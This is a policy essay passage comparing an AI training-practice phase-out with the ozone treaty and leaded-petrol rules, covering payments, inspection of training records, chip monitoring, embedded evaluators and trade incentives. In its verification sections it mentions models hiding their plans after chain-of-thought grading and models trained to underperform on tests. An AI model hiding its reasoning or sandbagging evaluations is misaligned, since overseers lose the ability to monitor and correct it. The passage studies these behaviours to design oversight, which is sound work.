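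The argument applies strongly to frontier AI developers. They are among the best-funded companies in the world, and several of their leaders have publicly warned about the dangers of the technology. It would be hard to justify to taxpayers giving a company public money to stop doing something its own leaders had called dangerous. Copying the ozone treaty's categories would make the payments even harder to justify, because the treaty counts China as a developing country. American and European taxpayers would then be paying Chinese AI companies that compete with their own.

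Payment can also encourage harmful work, because a company that expects a buyout has a reason to start. The Multilateral Fund limits this with cut-off dates. It doesn't pay to convert CFC equipment installed after 25 July 1995 or HCFC equipment installed after 21 September 2007. For HFCs in most developing countries, the cut-off is 1 January 2020, more than three years after governments adopted the Kigali Amendment, so a factory owner could install HFC equipment after the deal and still qualify.

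Three years would be far too generous in AI, where a developer can adopt a new training method within weeks. The cut-off would have to fall before negotiators first discussed payment in public, and a company would need dated training records to show that it qualified. Even then, a developer might expect governments to compensate companies for giving up the next practice they list, and so start work on whatever looks likely to be restricted.

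The case for paying is much stronger for people who had no part in creating the danger. A small hospital that has to replace its software, or a poorer country that accepts limits on a technology it has barely begun to use, gives something up for everyone else's safety. Governments could raise the money by charging frontier developers for large training runs or data centres. A charge equal to 0.1 per cent of the $3 trillion in committed spending would bring in $3 billion, more than four times the Multilateral Fund's budget for the next three years.

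## Verifying compliance

The Montreal Protocol has no inspectors who can enter a chemical plant uninvited. It relies on self-reports from member governments and on other records that can expose false ones.

### Reports, licences and help for countries that fall short

By 30 September each year, every government must tell the Ozone Secretariat how much of each controlled chemical its country made, imported and exported in the previous calendar year. The secretariat works out the country's consumption and compares it with the limit. Under this schedule, an overrun in January may stay unreported for 21 months. The check also can't catch a government that sends false figures, or a factory that hides its output from the government.

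Trade licences provide a second record. A 1997 amendment requires members to license imports and exports, so each legal shipment should appear in the files of two countries. If one country licenses 500 tonnes for export to a neighbour and the neighbour records only 300 arriving, officials know that 200 tonnes are unaccounted for. Customs officers can also open a shipment and test the gas with a portable analyser.

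When a country misses a limit, a committee of ten governments takes up the case. It usually asks for a plan with yearly targets, and the country may get money to carry it out. If the country ignores the plan, the members can caution it and then suspend some of its rights under the treaty, including trade rights. Russia told the other members in 1995 that it could not end CFC production on time. They supported international aid for Russia on condition that it reported regularly and restricted its exports. Russia closed its CFC plants at the end of 2000, almost five years late.

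This arrangement gives a country that is having trouble complying a reason to admit it early. An AI phase-out needs something similar, because developers have accidentally graded the chain of thought and may discover such accidents only by searching their past training. If every breach led to a heavy fine, a company would have good reason not to search. A regulator could waive or reduce penalties for accidents that a developer reports promptly, and reserve severe penalties for concealment.

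### Smuggled CFCs and false lead returns

CFC smuggling grew quickly in the 1990s. By 1995 the American tax on CFC-12 had reached $5.35 a pound, and legal production was about to end, but millions of cars still needed the gas for their air conditioners. Factories in Russia and developing countries were still making it cheaply. Estimates of the amount smuggled into the United States in the mid-1990s ranged from 10,000 to 20,000 tonnes a year.

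Many smugglers labelled new gas as recycled, because the treaty doesn't count recycled CFCs as consumption. Others declared that a shipment was only passing through a country and then sold it there. A chemist could confirm that a cylinder held CFC-12, but well-purified recycled gas consists of the same molecules as new gas. American officials therefore began asking importers to document which equipment the gas had come from.

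An AI rule that limits training but not *inference* (running a finished model) could have the same loophole, because a developer could label a training job as customer traffic. Inspectors would need records that show what the job did.

In the American lead programme, refiners sent the EPA quarterly returns listing the petrol they had made, the lead they had used and the rights they had traded. A company could create valuable rights by overstating its output of leaded petrol or understating its lead use. The EPA could catch this by checking that each trade appeared in both the buyer's and the seller's returns, and by comparing each refinery's reported lead use with the shipments that makers of lead additives reported separately. But the agency was slow to compare the records, and Congress's auditors criticised it for this in 1986, when false rights were already in circulation.

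AI regulators could ask chip makers, cloud companies and electricity suppliers for similar matching returns. These would help show how much computing power a developer had, though not what it trained.

### How scientists found hidden CFC-11 production

Manufacturers used CFC-11 mainly to make insulating foam. Governments reported almost no production after 2006, so the gas's concentration in the air should have fallen faster each year as old foam leaked less. *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11* (Montzka, Dutton and colleagues, 2018) showed that the decline instead slowed, from a steady 2.1 parts per trillion a year in 2002–2012 to 1.0 in 2015–17.

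The step from concentrations to emissions is a kind of bookkeeping. Sunlight in the stratosphere destroys a small share of the world's CFC-11 each year, and anything that factories and old foam release makes up part of the loss. So

emissions = natural loss − fall in the amount in the air.

One part per trillion of CFC-11 weighs about 23,000 tonnes across the whole atmosphere, and a molecule lasts about 57.5 years on average. A rough version of the calculation looks like this:

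| | 2002–12 | 2015–17 |
|---|---|---|
| Average concentration, parts per trillion | 247 | 230 |
| Natural loss (total ÷ 57.5), tonnes a year | 99,000 | 92,000 |
| Fall in the amount in the air, tonnes a year | 48,000 | 23,000 |
| Implied emissions, tonnes a year | 51,000 | 69,000 |

Using a more careful model, Montzka and colleagues estimated that CFC-11 emissions had risen from 54,000 to 67,000 tonnes a year, an increase of 13,000 ± 5,000. The actual uncertainty was larger, because changes in the winds that carry CFC-11 up to the stratosphere could also have slowed the decline in its atmospheric concentration. Three-dimensional simulations indicated that the increase might be as little as half the estimate.

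Other evidence suggested that the weather was not the only cause. The difference in CFC-11 concentration between the northern and southern hemispheres had grown by half, which usually means more emissions in the north. After 2012, CFC-11 levels at the Mauna Loa observatory in Hawaii began to rise and fall with those of industrial gases from eastern Asia. Leaks from old foam were an unlikely explanation, because the share escaping each year would have had to double in 15 years. The researchers concluded that someone was probably making CFC-11 without reporting it.

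A year later, Matt Rigby, Sunyoung Park and colleagues traced much of the global increase in emissions to eastern China, using measurements from Gosan in South Korea and Hateruma in Japan. They ran computer models that used weather data to simulate how pollution travels, as some of them recounted in Dialogue Earth. Emissions from eastern China were about 7,000 tonnes a year higher in 2014–17 than in 2008–12, mostly from around the provinces of Shandong and Hebei, according to Nature Asia. The region accounted for 40 to 60 per cent of the global increase, and perhaps more. Nobody has identified the source of the rest, partly because large areas of the world have no monitoring station nearby.

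Air measurements could trace CFC-11 emissions to a province but not to a particular factory. The Environmental Investigation Agency (EIA), a campaign group, sent investigators to China soon after the 2018 paper and found widespread illegal use of CFC-11 by foam makers, according to its *New atmospheric study pinpoints large-scale CFC-11 emissions in eastern China*. Another clue was that emissions of carbon tetrachloride and CFC-12, which can escape when factories make CFC-11, were also high in eastern China, according to *A renewed rise in global HCFC-141b emissions between 2017–2021*.

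China inspected its foam and chemical industries in 2018 and 2019 and closed some illegal plants, but found far less production than the measurements implied. In February 2021 scientists reported that global emissions had fallen by 18,000 ± 6,000 tonnes between 2018 and 2019, back to roughly their level before the rise. The gap between the hemispheres had started to shrink around the middle of 2018, within months of the first paper. Some producers may have stopped simply because they learned that scientists could detect them.

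This success came years after emissions began to rise in about 2013. The first paper appeared in May 2018, and the emissions were not traced to eastern China until May 2019. One reason for the delay is that nobody knows exactly how fast old equipment leaks, so a modest illegal source is hard to distinguish from an underestimated legal one. *Joint inference of CFC lifetimes and banks suggests previously unidentified emissions* identifies this uncertainty as a limit on measuring illicit emissions. Most of the illegal gas also went into foam, where it will leak for decades. Estimates of how much this added to the bank, the material still held in products, range from 90,000 to 725,000 tonnes.

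### HFC-23 and what the air can't settle

A discrepancy can persist after scientists find it, as happened with HFC-23, the waste gas from making HCFC-22. China and India, which made most of the world's HCFC-22, began programmes in 2015 to destroy the waste. On the figures they reported, global emissions should have fallen by 87 per cent between 2014 and 2017. But air measurements put emissions in 2018 at 15,900 tonnes, the highest on record. The measurements alone couldn't show whether factories were destroying much less than they reported or a lot of HFC-23 was coming from sources that nobody had counted.

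Emissions of HCFC-141b, a gas that replaced CFC-11 in foams, rose between 2017 and 2021 while reported production fell. The rise could have come from unreported production or from the scrapping of many old refrigerators. *Bayesian modeling of HFC production pipeline suggests growth in unreported CFC by-product* compares measured emissions with what reported production should release, and infers that some CFC production is missing from the reports. Denser sampling helps trace emissions to their sources. *CCl4 emissions in eastern China during 2021–2022* used about 12,000 air samples from two sites to estimate the region's carbon tetrachloride emissions at 7,600 ± 1,700 tonnes a year and to identify the industries they probably came from.

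Despite these limits, atmospheric monitoring gave the treaty's members a check that no government or company controlled. A producer could lie to its government, and a government could lie to the secretariat, but instruments in Hawaii could still detect the gas. AI training uses electricity and gives off heat, but neither reveals the training method. Anyone checking an AI phase-out therefore needs access to other evidence, which usually requires the cooperation of the company or country that might be cheating.

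### What AI developers leave to inspect

| Evidence | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Chips and data centres | The most computing an owner could have done | What the chips computed |
| Power use | That a large site exists and is busy | Whether it is training a model or serving customers |
| Training logs | Data, rewards and settings for each recorded run | Runs that the developer left out |
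| Checkpoints (copies of the parameters saved during training) | The model's design and how it changed | Why it changed, without the logs and code |
| Embedded evaluators | How staff work in practice, and whether documents match it | Anything outside the access they have |
| Whistleblowers | Hidden projects and intentions | That nothing is wrong, when nobody speaks up |
| Tests of finished models | That a model has a certain ability | That it lacks one, or how the developer trained it |

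The physical evidence in the top two rows is the hardest to fake, and Scher and colleagues build their proposed agreement around it. Countries would locate existing AI chips, track new ones from the factory, and monitor how they are used. This is feasible because frontier training needs thousands of expensive, specialised chips, and very few companies can make them. To find existing chips, governments would combine sales records, compulsory declarations, electricity data, intelligence and surprise inspections. Voluntary declarations would not be enough, because the United States and China would each assume that the other was hiding some of its chips.

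### Why size is easier to check than method

The number of chips sets a ceiling on the size of a training run:

operations ≤ chips × operations per second per chip × seconds.

Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, manages roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second in a large training run. At that speed, the two thresholds in MIRI's proposal would take this long to reach:

| Chips | 10²² FLOP (needs approval) | 10²⁴ FLOP (prohibited above this) |
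|---|---|---|
| 16 | 18 days | 5 years |
| 1,000 | 7 hours | 29 days |
| 100,000 | 4 minutes | 7 hours |

The top row helps explain why the agreement, in the 2026 conference version of Scher and colleagues' paper, would prohibit anyone from keeping more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored site. Someone with a single cluster of that size would need five years to reach the cap, but a cheater who linked sixty of them over the internet could reach it in about a month. Inspectors would therefore need to know where chips are even when each group is small.

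The ceiling holds even if the owner is dishonest, but it is of little use at a very large site. A data centre with 100,000 H100s can carry out about 10²⁶ operations in a month. Even if inspectors can account for 99 per cent of them, the remaining 1 per cent is 10²⁴ operations, enough for a training run at the cap. Inspectors would therefore have to monitor what the chips do as well as count them. Scher and colleagues want tamper-resistant monitoring mechanisms built into the chips, but these are at an early stage, so inspectors would begin with ongoing physical access.

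Power data has similar limits. A site of that size draws around 140 megawatts, about as much as 100,000 American homes, so it is hard to hide from a satellite or an electricity company. Pretraining can cause distinctive swings in power as thousands of chips pause and resume together, but an owner can smooth these out with batteries or dummy calculations. Reinforcement learning is harder to recognise because the model spends most of its time writing attempts at tasks, which looks much like answering customers' requests.

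The training method leaves even less evidence visible from outside. Suppose two developers run reinforcement learning on the same model, with the same tasks and chips. One sends the grader only the final answer, while the other also sends the chain of thought. Their power use would be almost identical, and their code might differ by only a single line.

#### Replaying parts of a run

An inspector with access to the developer's records could find that line. In 2023 Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to check such records without repeating a whole run. The developer's chips would regularly save a fingerprint of the model's parameters, and the developer would keep the matching checkpoints, data and code. Inspectors would pick a few stretches of training, rerun each from its starting checkpoint, and see whether the result matched the next checkpoint. They would have to allow for small rounding differences,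 because chips don't always add numbers in the same order.

To check for grading of the chain of thought, inspectors could replay individual attempts with altered reasoning, the test that Redwood suggested to developers. If a fraction f of attempts breaks the rule and inspectors choose k of them at random, the chance of finding at least one is

1 − (1 − f)ᵏ.

Inspectors would have needed 36 replays for a 95 per cent chance of catching the error that affected about 8 per cent of Claude Mythos Preview's training episodes. They would have needed about 200 for the same chance of catching the one that affected 1.5 per cent of attempts for GPT-5.4 Thinking. Both numbers are small compared with the size of a training run, so sampling seems to require little work. But inspectors can only sample from runs they know about. A developer could show them a clean run and hide another, so they would also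 need to check the records against the company's total computing capacity.

Replays also expose trade secrets, including data and training techniques that competitors would pay a great deal for. To limit this exposure, inspectors could work only on the developer's premises and take away only the result. That might satisfy a company that trusts its own government's inspectors, but an American company seems less likely to let a Chinese team read its training code, or the reverse.

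### Why research is the hardest to restrict

Limits on training can't hold for long if research continues. Scher and colleagues assume that the computing needed to train a given model falls to a third each year. At that rate, 16 chips that need five years to train a model at the cap today would need about 67 days in three years' time. Inspectors would have to track ever smaller groups of chips and eventually consumer computers, which Scher and colleagues consider morally undesirable even if it is possible. They therefore reluctantly propose restricting research into better training methods too.

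A restriction on algorithm research is hard to verify because inspectors have to look for ideas. A researcher can work out a new algorithm on paper, test it in a run too small to need permission, and pass it on in conversation. It helps most that few people can do this work, probably thousands or tens of thousands worldwide. Governments would interview them, protect whistleblowers and gather intelligence. Inspectors would also check that medium-sized training runs used only approved methods, since an unfamiliar method would suggest that somebody had been doing forbidden research.

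The list of approved methods is the most promising part, because most ideas matter only once somebody uses them at scale. It would still miss a method that works well in small runs. Critics of surveillance have good reason to worry about the interviews, because a government that keeps a register of researchers and questions them about their work could use it for other purposes. Phasing out a single listed practice avoids most of this risk, provided the ban applies only to covered training runs and researchers may still study the practice.

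### Evaluators inside the company

Because the best evidence about methods is inside companies, several proposals would put outsiders there permanently. In September 2026, Amodei called for every frontier company to give "embedded evaluators" the same sort of access employees have, and committed Anthropic to doing so. He compared them to the supervisors that some regulators place inside banks.

METR had already tried a more limited version. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the raw chains of thought, for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). METR was looking for risks from AI agents that the companies used themselves rather than checking compliance with a rule, but the project showed that four competitors would give the same outside organization access to their internal models.

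In October, Anthropic went further and gave six METR employees company equipment, workspace in its offices and the use of internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic can't veto their conclusions but can require them to remove some sensitive information. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also names SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture as evaluators. The company has signed a White House accord in which AI companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

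The first results show both the value of the access and its limits. METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) in early November. METR could state its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR had the right to disclose the redactions, and it listed the kinds of evidence it could not discuss. Readers therefore know how much they have to take on trust, but they can't check the reasoning. METR also found that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so even full access didn't settle the matter.

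SE Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, answers the title's question with a flat no. The essay appeared a month before the six evaluators moved in, and makes four main complaints:

- METR's staff have social ties to AI companies, and it shares a research centre with some of their employees.
- It has about 35 employees, against thousands at Anthropic.
- It refuses cash from AI companies but accepts free use of their models, and some of its funding traces back to investors in Anthropic.
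- Anthropic can end the arrangement whenever it likes.

The complaint about independence is serious, though METR's record suggests that it doesn't simply protect its friends. In May 2026, it reviewed an Anthropic risk report and said publicly that the section on AI research did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a weak staff survey (METR, 2026). The lack of legal authority matters more for a phase-out. A bank can't dismiss its supervisors after an unwelcome finding. A law could give AI evaluators the same protection, a right to see reward code, job records and every covered run, and funding from a levy that companies can't withhold.

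A company's staff may notice things that visiting inspectors miss. Whistleblowers can reveal a secret project or explain why a team changed a line of code, but nobody can schedule their reports. Whistleblower protections would have to cover reports of any breach of the phase-out, because an employee may not be able to show that a particular training run was dangerous. Better security can reduce the number of potential witnesses. *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that Anthropic has set up highly restricted computing clusters to protect its models from theft. Fewer people can see what happens inside such a cluster.

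### Is Anthropic's delay real?

Anthropic announced that it had put off pretraining its next model from November to January, which is a small test of these methods. In the comments on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), one reader asked how anyone could distinguish the announcement from public relations. Anthropic might just have finished pretraining one set of models and moved on to later stages of training, as it would have done anyway.

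Other readers gave reasons to believe the company. One thought a fake pause would sacrifice its reputation for very little gain, and another expected an insider to expose it. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company is moving more than 100 technical employees from reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference to safety and security work. Those moves take staff away from building and running models, and former colleagues and business contacts would probably notice if they never happened. But a company between two pretraining runs could also spare some of its pretraining staff.

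Power data would hardly help, because Anthropic can use the same chips for other work during the delay. An earlier pause shows how little outsiders can see. Anthropic stopped training some unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents reported in late July, and the public learned of it from the company itself (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*).

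An evaluator inside the company could do much better, because job records would show whether a large pretraining run began in November or December. To show that the company had delayed the run, the evaluator would also need a plan, dated before the decision, that scheduled it for November, and evidence that the chips and data were ready by then. Even so, technical problems might have delayed the run anyway.

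No inspector can fully verify what a company would otherwise have done. A phase-out should therefore set rules about events, such as "no covered pretraining run before 15 January", and avoid crediting companies for doing less than they had planned. The Multilateral Fund and the German coal tenders had trouble with claims about what companies would otherwise have done when they paid for closures.

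### The five candidates compared

| Candidate | Best evidence | Easiest way to hide it | How well inspectors could check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training above a compute cap | Chip counts, site monitoring, job records | Split the run across sites, or label it as inference | Well, even with limited cooperation |
| Deep latent reasoning | Model code and checkpoints | Show inspectors a different model | Well, with access to the model |
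| Grading the chain of thought | Reward code, logs and replays | Leave a run out of the records | Fairly well, but only from inside |
| Using a new model to build its successor | Records of who used which model, and for what | Describe the work as safety research or routine coding | Poorly in general; fairly well for a waiting period |
| A dangerous capability | Tests by skilled outsiders | Train the model to perform badly in tests | Well if they find it; poorly if they don't |

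To check for latent reasoning, the inspector can calculate the model's serial depth from its code, then compare its answers with those of the model the developer actually uses. The developer would struggle to substitute a fake, because the two models would have to give the same answers. Grading the chain of thought is harder to detect because it leaves no reliable trace in the finished model. A model may hide its plans because the developer graded its chain of thought, or because training on its answers had the same effect.

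A waiting period lets an evaluator check dates and access instead of judging the purpose of research. The company could block its research teams from using the new model until the period ends, and the evaluator could verify the block. If safety teams may use the model during the wait, as Anthropic allows, the evaluator would still have to judge the purpose of their work.

Four of these five checks depend on records that a developer could delete or never create. An AI phase-out could therefore start with record-keeping, as the ozone treaty started with a freeze. It could require developers to keep reward code, grader inputs, checkpoints and job records for every covered run, starting at least a year before the first limit applies. Inspectors could then practise on real records while mistakes carry no penalty, and learn which records they need.

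## Bringing in countries and companies and keeping them in

An inspector can demand a developer's records only in a country whose government has accepted the rules. A company that dislikes the rules can train its models in a country that hasn't accepted them, and that country may welcome the business. The negotiators of the Montreal Protocol worried in 1987 that chemical plants would move in the same way, so they wrote the treaty to make it expensive for countries to stay out.

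### Why countries joined the Montreal Protocol

The United States used about 30 per cent of the world's CFCs in the mid-1980s. Before the country ratified the Montreal Protocol, the EPA estimated what the treaty's limits would be worth to Americans. The economist Scott Barrett later used these estimates to explain why the United States wanted a treaty.

| | All members make the cuts | The United States cuts alone |
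|---|---|---|
| Benefits | 3,575 | 1,373 |
| Costs | 21 | 21 |
| Net benefit | 3,554 | 1,352 |

Most of the benefits came from preventing deaths from skin cancer up to the year 2165, so the totals depend heavily on how one values lives in the distant future. But even if the EPA had overstated the benefits by a factor of fifty, they would still have exceeded the costs of the United States acting alone. A treaty was better still, because the United States could get less than 40 per cent of the possible benefit by itself.

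Smaller users had more reason to wait for others, so the treaty would take effect only when it had been ratified by at least 11 countries that together used at least two-thirds of the world's controlled chemicals. No government therefore had to start cutting its use while most of the largest users carried on as before. The treaty took effect on schedule in January 1989, when its members used more than 80 per cent of these chemicals.

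The other part was a set of bans on trade with non-members. From 1990 members could not import the listed chemicals from them, and from 1993 they could not export the chemicals to them. From 1993 most members also stopped importing refrigerators, air conditioners and other goods that contained the chemicals. A non-member could escape the bans by showing that it kept to the treaty's limits.

South Korea exported cars and electrical goods and was building up its own CFC industry. It joined the Montreal Protocol in 1992, seemingly in large part because it risked losing export markets. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992, after members had promised to help pay for the switch away from CFCs, so the trade bans were not the only reason countries joined.

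The negotiators also considered banning goods made with CFCs but containing none, such as circuit boards cleaned with CFC-113. The members gave up on this ban in 1993 because customs officers had no practical way to recognise such goods. An AI treaty would have the same problem from the start, because grading the chain of thought leaves no reliable trace in a finished model. An importing country would have to ask for training records and bar any model that came without them.

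### How trade measures changed the payoffs

In *Environment and Statecraft* (2003), Barrett argues that the trade bans changed governments' incentives. Normally a country benefits from other countries' cuts whether or not it makes its own, so it does best by staying out. Under a trade ban, a country that stays out loses trade with the members, and it loses more as more countries join.

A small invented example shows the effect. Eleven identical countries decide whether to join. A country that joins spends 4 on cuts, and its cuts bring a benefit of 1 to every country, including itself. A trade ban costs each side t for every pair of countries it separates. If k of the other ten countries have joined, the last one gets

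payoff from joining = (k + 1) − 4 − t × (10 − k)

payoff from staying out = k − t × k.

The table compares no ban (t = 0) with a ban (t = 1).

| Others that have joined | No ban: join | No ban: stay out | Ban: join | Ban: stay out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −3 | 0 | −13 | 0 |
| 6 | 3 | 6 | −1 | 0 |
| 7 | 4 | 7 | 1 | 0 |
| 10 | 7 | 10 | 7 | 0 |

Without a trade ban, a country always does better by 3 if it stays out, even though all eleven would be better off if everyone joined. With a ban, a country does better by joining once seven others have. Joining before then is a mistake, because the new member loses its trade with most of the world. The two-thirds rule and the trade bans should therefore be used together, because the rule kept the bans from starting while the club was too small to attract anyone.

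A threat to stop trading is often hard to believe, because carrying it out also hurts the country that made it. Barrett thinks this one was credible because members had their own reason to carry it out. If they had kept buying from non-members, CFC production would have moved there and offset the members' cuts.

### The same game when a holdout gains a lead

In the ozone game, a country that stays out saves the cost of the cuts, and in an AI race it may also get ahead of the countries that stopped. Suppose the other ten countries have given up a practice, and being the only one to keep it gives a military or commercial lead worth 12.

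| All ten others have joined | Join | Stay out |
|---|---|---|
| Ozone, no trade ban | 7 | 10 |
| Ozone, trade ban (t = 1) | 7 | 0 |
| AI race, no trade ban | 7 | 22 |
| AI race, same trade ban | 7 | 12 |
| AI race, trade ban twice as costly (t = 2) | 7 | 2 |

The trade ban that was more than enough for ozone now fails, because the loss of trade has to exceed 15, rather than 3, to bring the last country in. A single AI holdout might also overtake the members or cause the disaster they had tried to prevent, whereas a small country that kept using CFCs barely slowed the ozone layer's recovery. Members who expect a holdout will be tempted to leave first.

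How large the lead looks depends on how dangerous a government thinks the practice is. If it expects a disaster with probability p, and a disaster would cost it 60, the lead is worth

12 × (1 − p) − 60 × p = 12 − 72p.

This is still 11.3 at a 1 per cent risk, but it falls to zero at a risk of one in six, where the holdout has no more to gain than it had with CFCs. Evidence that convinces rival governments of the danger may therefore help an AI agreement more than any trade penalty they could realistically impose.

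Which practice is being phased out also matters. Developers who stop grading the chain of thought give up little, so those who continue probably gain only a small lead, and the ozone table is a decent guide. If deep latent reasoning turned out to be ten times as efficient, or if automated research sped up every later model, the AI table would apply in full.

An AI treaty would also need its own rule for when it takes effect. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that the United States had about three-quarters of the computing power in the AI supercomputers it tracked, and China about 15 per cent. If those shares still roughly hold, a two-thirds threshold based on computing power would let the treaty start with the United States as the only large member. A 90 per cent threshold would require both countries. Naming the countries that must ratify would ensure that the treaty doesn't start without them,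 but it would also give each of them a veto. The 1996 treaty banning nuclear test explosions names 44 countries, and it is still not in force because several of them, including the United States and China, have never ratified it.

### Leaded petrol without a treaty

Governments ended leaded petrol one country at a time. Japan was the first, in the 1980s. The United States banned the last of it for road vehicles in 1996, and China, India and most of the European Union had stopped by about 2000. Countries in sub-Saharan Africa agreed on a common goal in Dakar in 2001, and nearly all had met it by the start of 2006. North Korea, Myanmar and Afghanistan kept using leaded petrol for roughly another decade. Yemen, Iraq and Algeria continued even longer, and Algeria was the last to stop.

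Ending the use of leaded petrol took more than three decades from the first national ban. CFC production had generally ended, including in developing countries, 23 years after the Montreal Protocol was signed. In theory, lead was the easier problem. It mostly poisons people in the country that burns it, so a government gains from its own ban whatever its neighbours do, and doesn't need the threat of trade penalties as a reason to act. Many of the countries that acted late lacked money for refineries and good information about the harm.

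They also had a willing supplier in Britain. The country stopped general sales of leaded petrol at the end of 1999, but a plant at Ellesmere Port went on making tetraethyl lead for export. In 2010 its owner, Innospec, and a subsidiary pleaded guilty in American and British courts over bribes to officials in Iraq and Indonesia. In Iraq, the company had paid officials to make sure a rival additive failed a field test. An international convention on trade in hazardous chemicals had covered lead additives since 2004, but it required only the importing government's consent, and Innospec was bribing officials in the governments that gave it. An export ban like the Montreal Protocol's would have cut off the supply.

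If countries retire an AI practice through separate national laws, some will probably act long after the others, as happened with leaded petrol, and the delay would do more damage. Leaded petrol burned in Algeria, the last country to stop selling it, mainly harmed Algerians, but one well-equipped data centre in the last country to act on AI could produce a model that people everywhere then use.

### Is Montreal a fair precedent?

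Critics call the ozone treaty an unusually easy case. A handful of chemical companies made most CFCs, which brought in only about 2 per cent of DuPont's revenue. The EPA estimated the total American cost at $21 billion, and usable substitutes arrived within a few years. AI is far more central to the companies that make it and to the wider economy. Martin's *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* cites a projection that AI investment will be as much as 2.5 per cent of American GDP next year, and notes that Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to sell shares to the public at valuations above a trillion dollars.

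The Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, supports the critics. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein compared the EPA's figures for Montreal with an estimate for Kyoto that put the cost to the United States at $325 billion and the benefit at $12 billion. Many people would dispute the benefit figure, but American politicians acted as if it were about right. The United States never ratified Kyoto, which had no trade bans to pressure countries into joining. Many of the same diplomats and governments had worked on both treaties, so the difference in payoffs explains the different outcomes better than a difference in skill does.

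Defenders of the precedent answer that frontier AI is at least as concentrated as CFCs were, because only a few companies train frontier models and the supply of chips is narrower than anything in the chemical industry. One Dutch company, ASML, makes all the machines that print the finest chip patterns. TSMC in Taiwan makes most of the advanced chips, and three companies make nearly all the fast memory used with them. Nobody can quickly build a second ASML, whereas a competent chemical firm could build a CFC plant. Members who controlled these companies could therefore cut a holdout off from new chips, much as the Montreal Protocol's members cut holdouts off from CFCs.

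The United States already restricts sales of advanced chips to China, whether or not China accepts any limits on AI. This weakens an otherwise good plan, because in Barrett's game a penalty works only if joining removes it. Amodei wants the United States to seek coordination with China on safety while "holding the line on export controls", which would withhold the most valuable inducement. His position has some merit, since a country that joined and later left would keep the chips it had bought. China also makes its own chips and dominates the supply of rare earths, so it could respond to a trade ban with one of its own.

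The two sides are partly arguing about different things. A concentrated industry makes a rule easier to enforce, while low costs and good substitutes make governments want the rule. Ending the grading of the chain of thought has both advantages, so the Montreal Protocol seems a fair precedent for it. A low compute cap has only the advantage of a concentrated industry.

#### Where arms control fits better

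When a practice appeals mainly because it offers a military lead, treaties between armed rivals are the closer model. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited the tonnage of warships and the calibre of their guns, both of which a rival could estimate from outside. In the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, which lasted 30 years, the United States and the Soviet Union gave up most missile defences because each feared how the other would respond to them. Countries complied with both treaties because they could watch each other and match any breach, and trade penalties played little part.

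The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors, so rivals couldn't watch each other. In 1992 the Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted that the Soviet Union had broken it. A ban on an AI training method would face a similar problem, because outsiders can't see a training method the way they can see warships.

*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026), a workshop paper from July, argues that governments let international inspectors into their nuclear plants for the first time because they strongly believed that nuclear war was an unacceptable danger. President Kennedy reportedly put the odds that the Cuban missile crisis would lead to nuclear war at one in three or worse. Finke assumes that governments negotiating an AI agreement would be about as worried about AI, since many leading figures in American and Chinese AI have signed a statement comparing its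 risks to those of nuclear war. The signatories may be that worried, but it is much less clear that their governments are.

### What exists in December 2026

#### Company agreements

On 12 September 2026 Amodei published an essay urging the industry to slow down together. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed. Martin describes the companies as seeing themselves in a kind of prisoner's dilemma, in which neither Anthropic nor OpenAI will slow down without some assurance that the other won't take advantage. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) objects that Anthropic was winning the race when its chief executive proposed to pace it, and argues that the industry should not be left to regulate itself.

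Six days after the essay, four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. They argue that the companies agreed to improve their products more slowly than competition would require, and that this makes a subscription worth less (Huamani, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, 2026). They don't object to a company slowing down on its own. They also don't object to companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation (Fortune, *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws*, 2026).

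The plaintiffs will have to prove an actual agreement, and public replies to an essay may not amount to one. A real agreement to slow down would face much greater legal risk. American antitrust law generally forbids rivals from agreeing to limit what they produce, and courts rarely excuse them for good intentions. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding and refused to consider the argument that cheap bids led to unsafe buildings. In 1969 the Justice Department sued the big American carmakers for agreeing not to compete over smog controls, and the companies settled.

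Amodei had anticipated this and asked the government to mediate talks between the companies "or at least enable" them. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that companies have since asked Congress and regulators for a broad antitrust exemption. Andrew Ferguson, the chair of the Federal Trade Commission, questioned the sincerity of companies that want both safety rules and antitrust exemptions (Law360, *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*). *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request a ruse.

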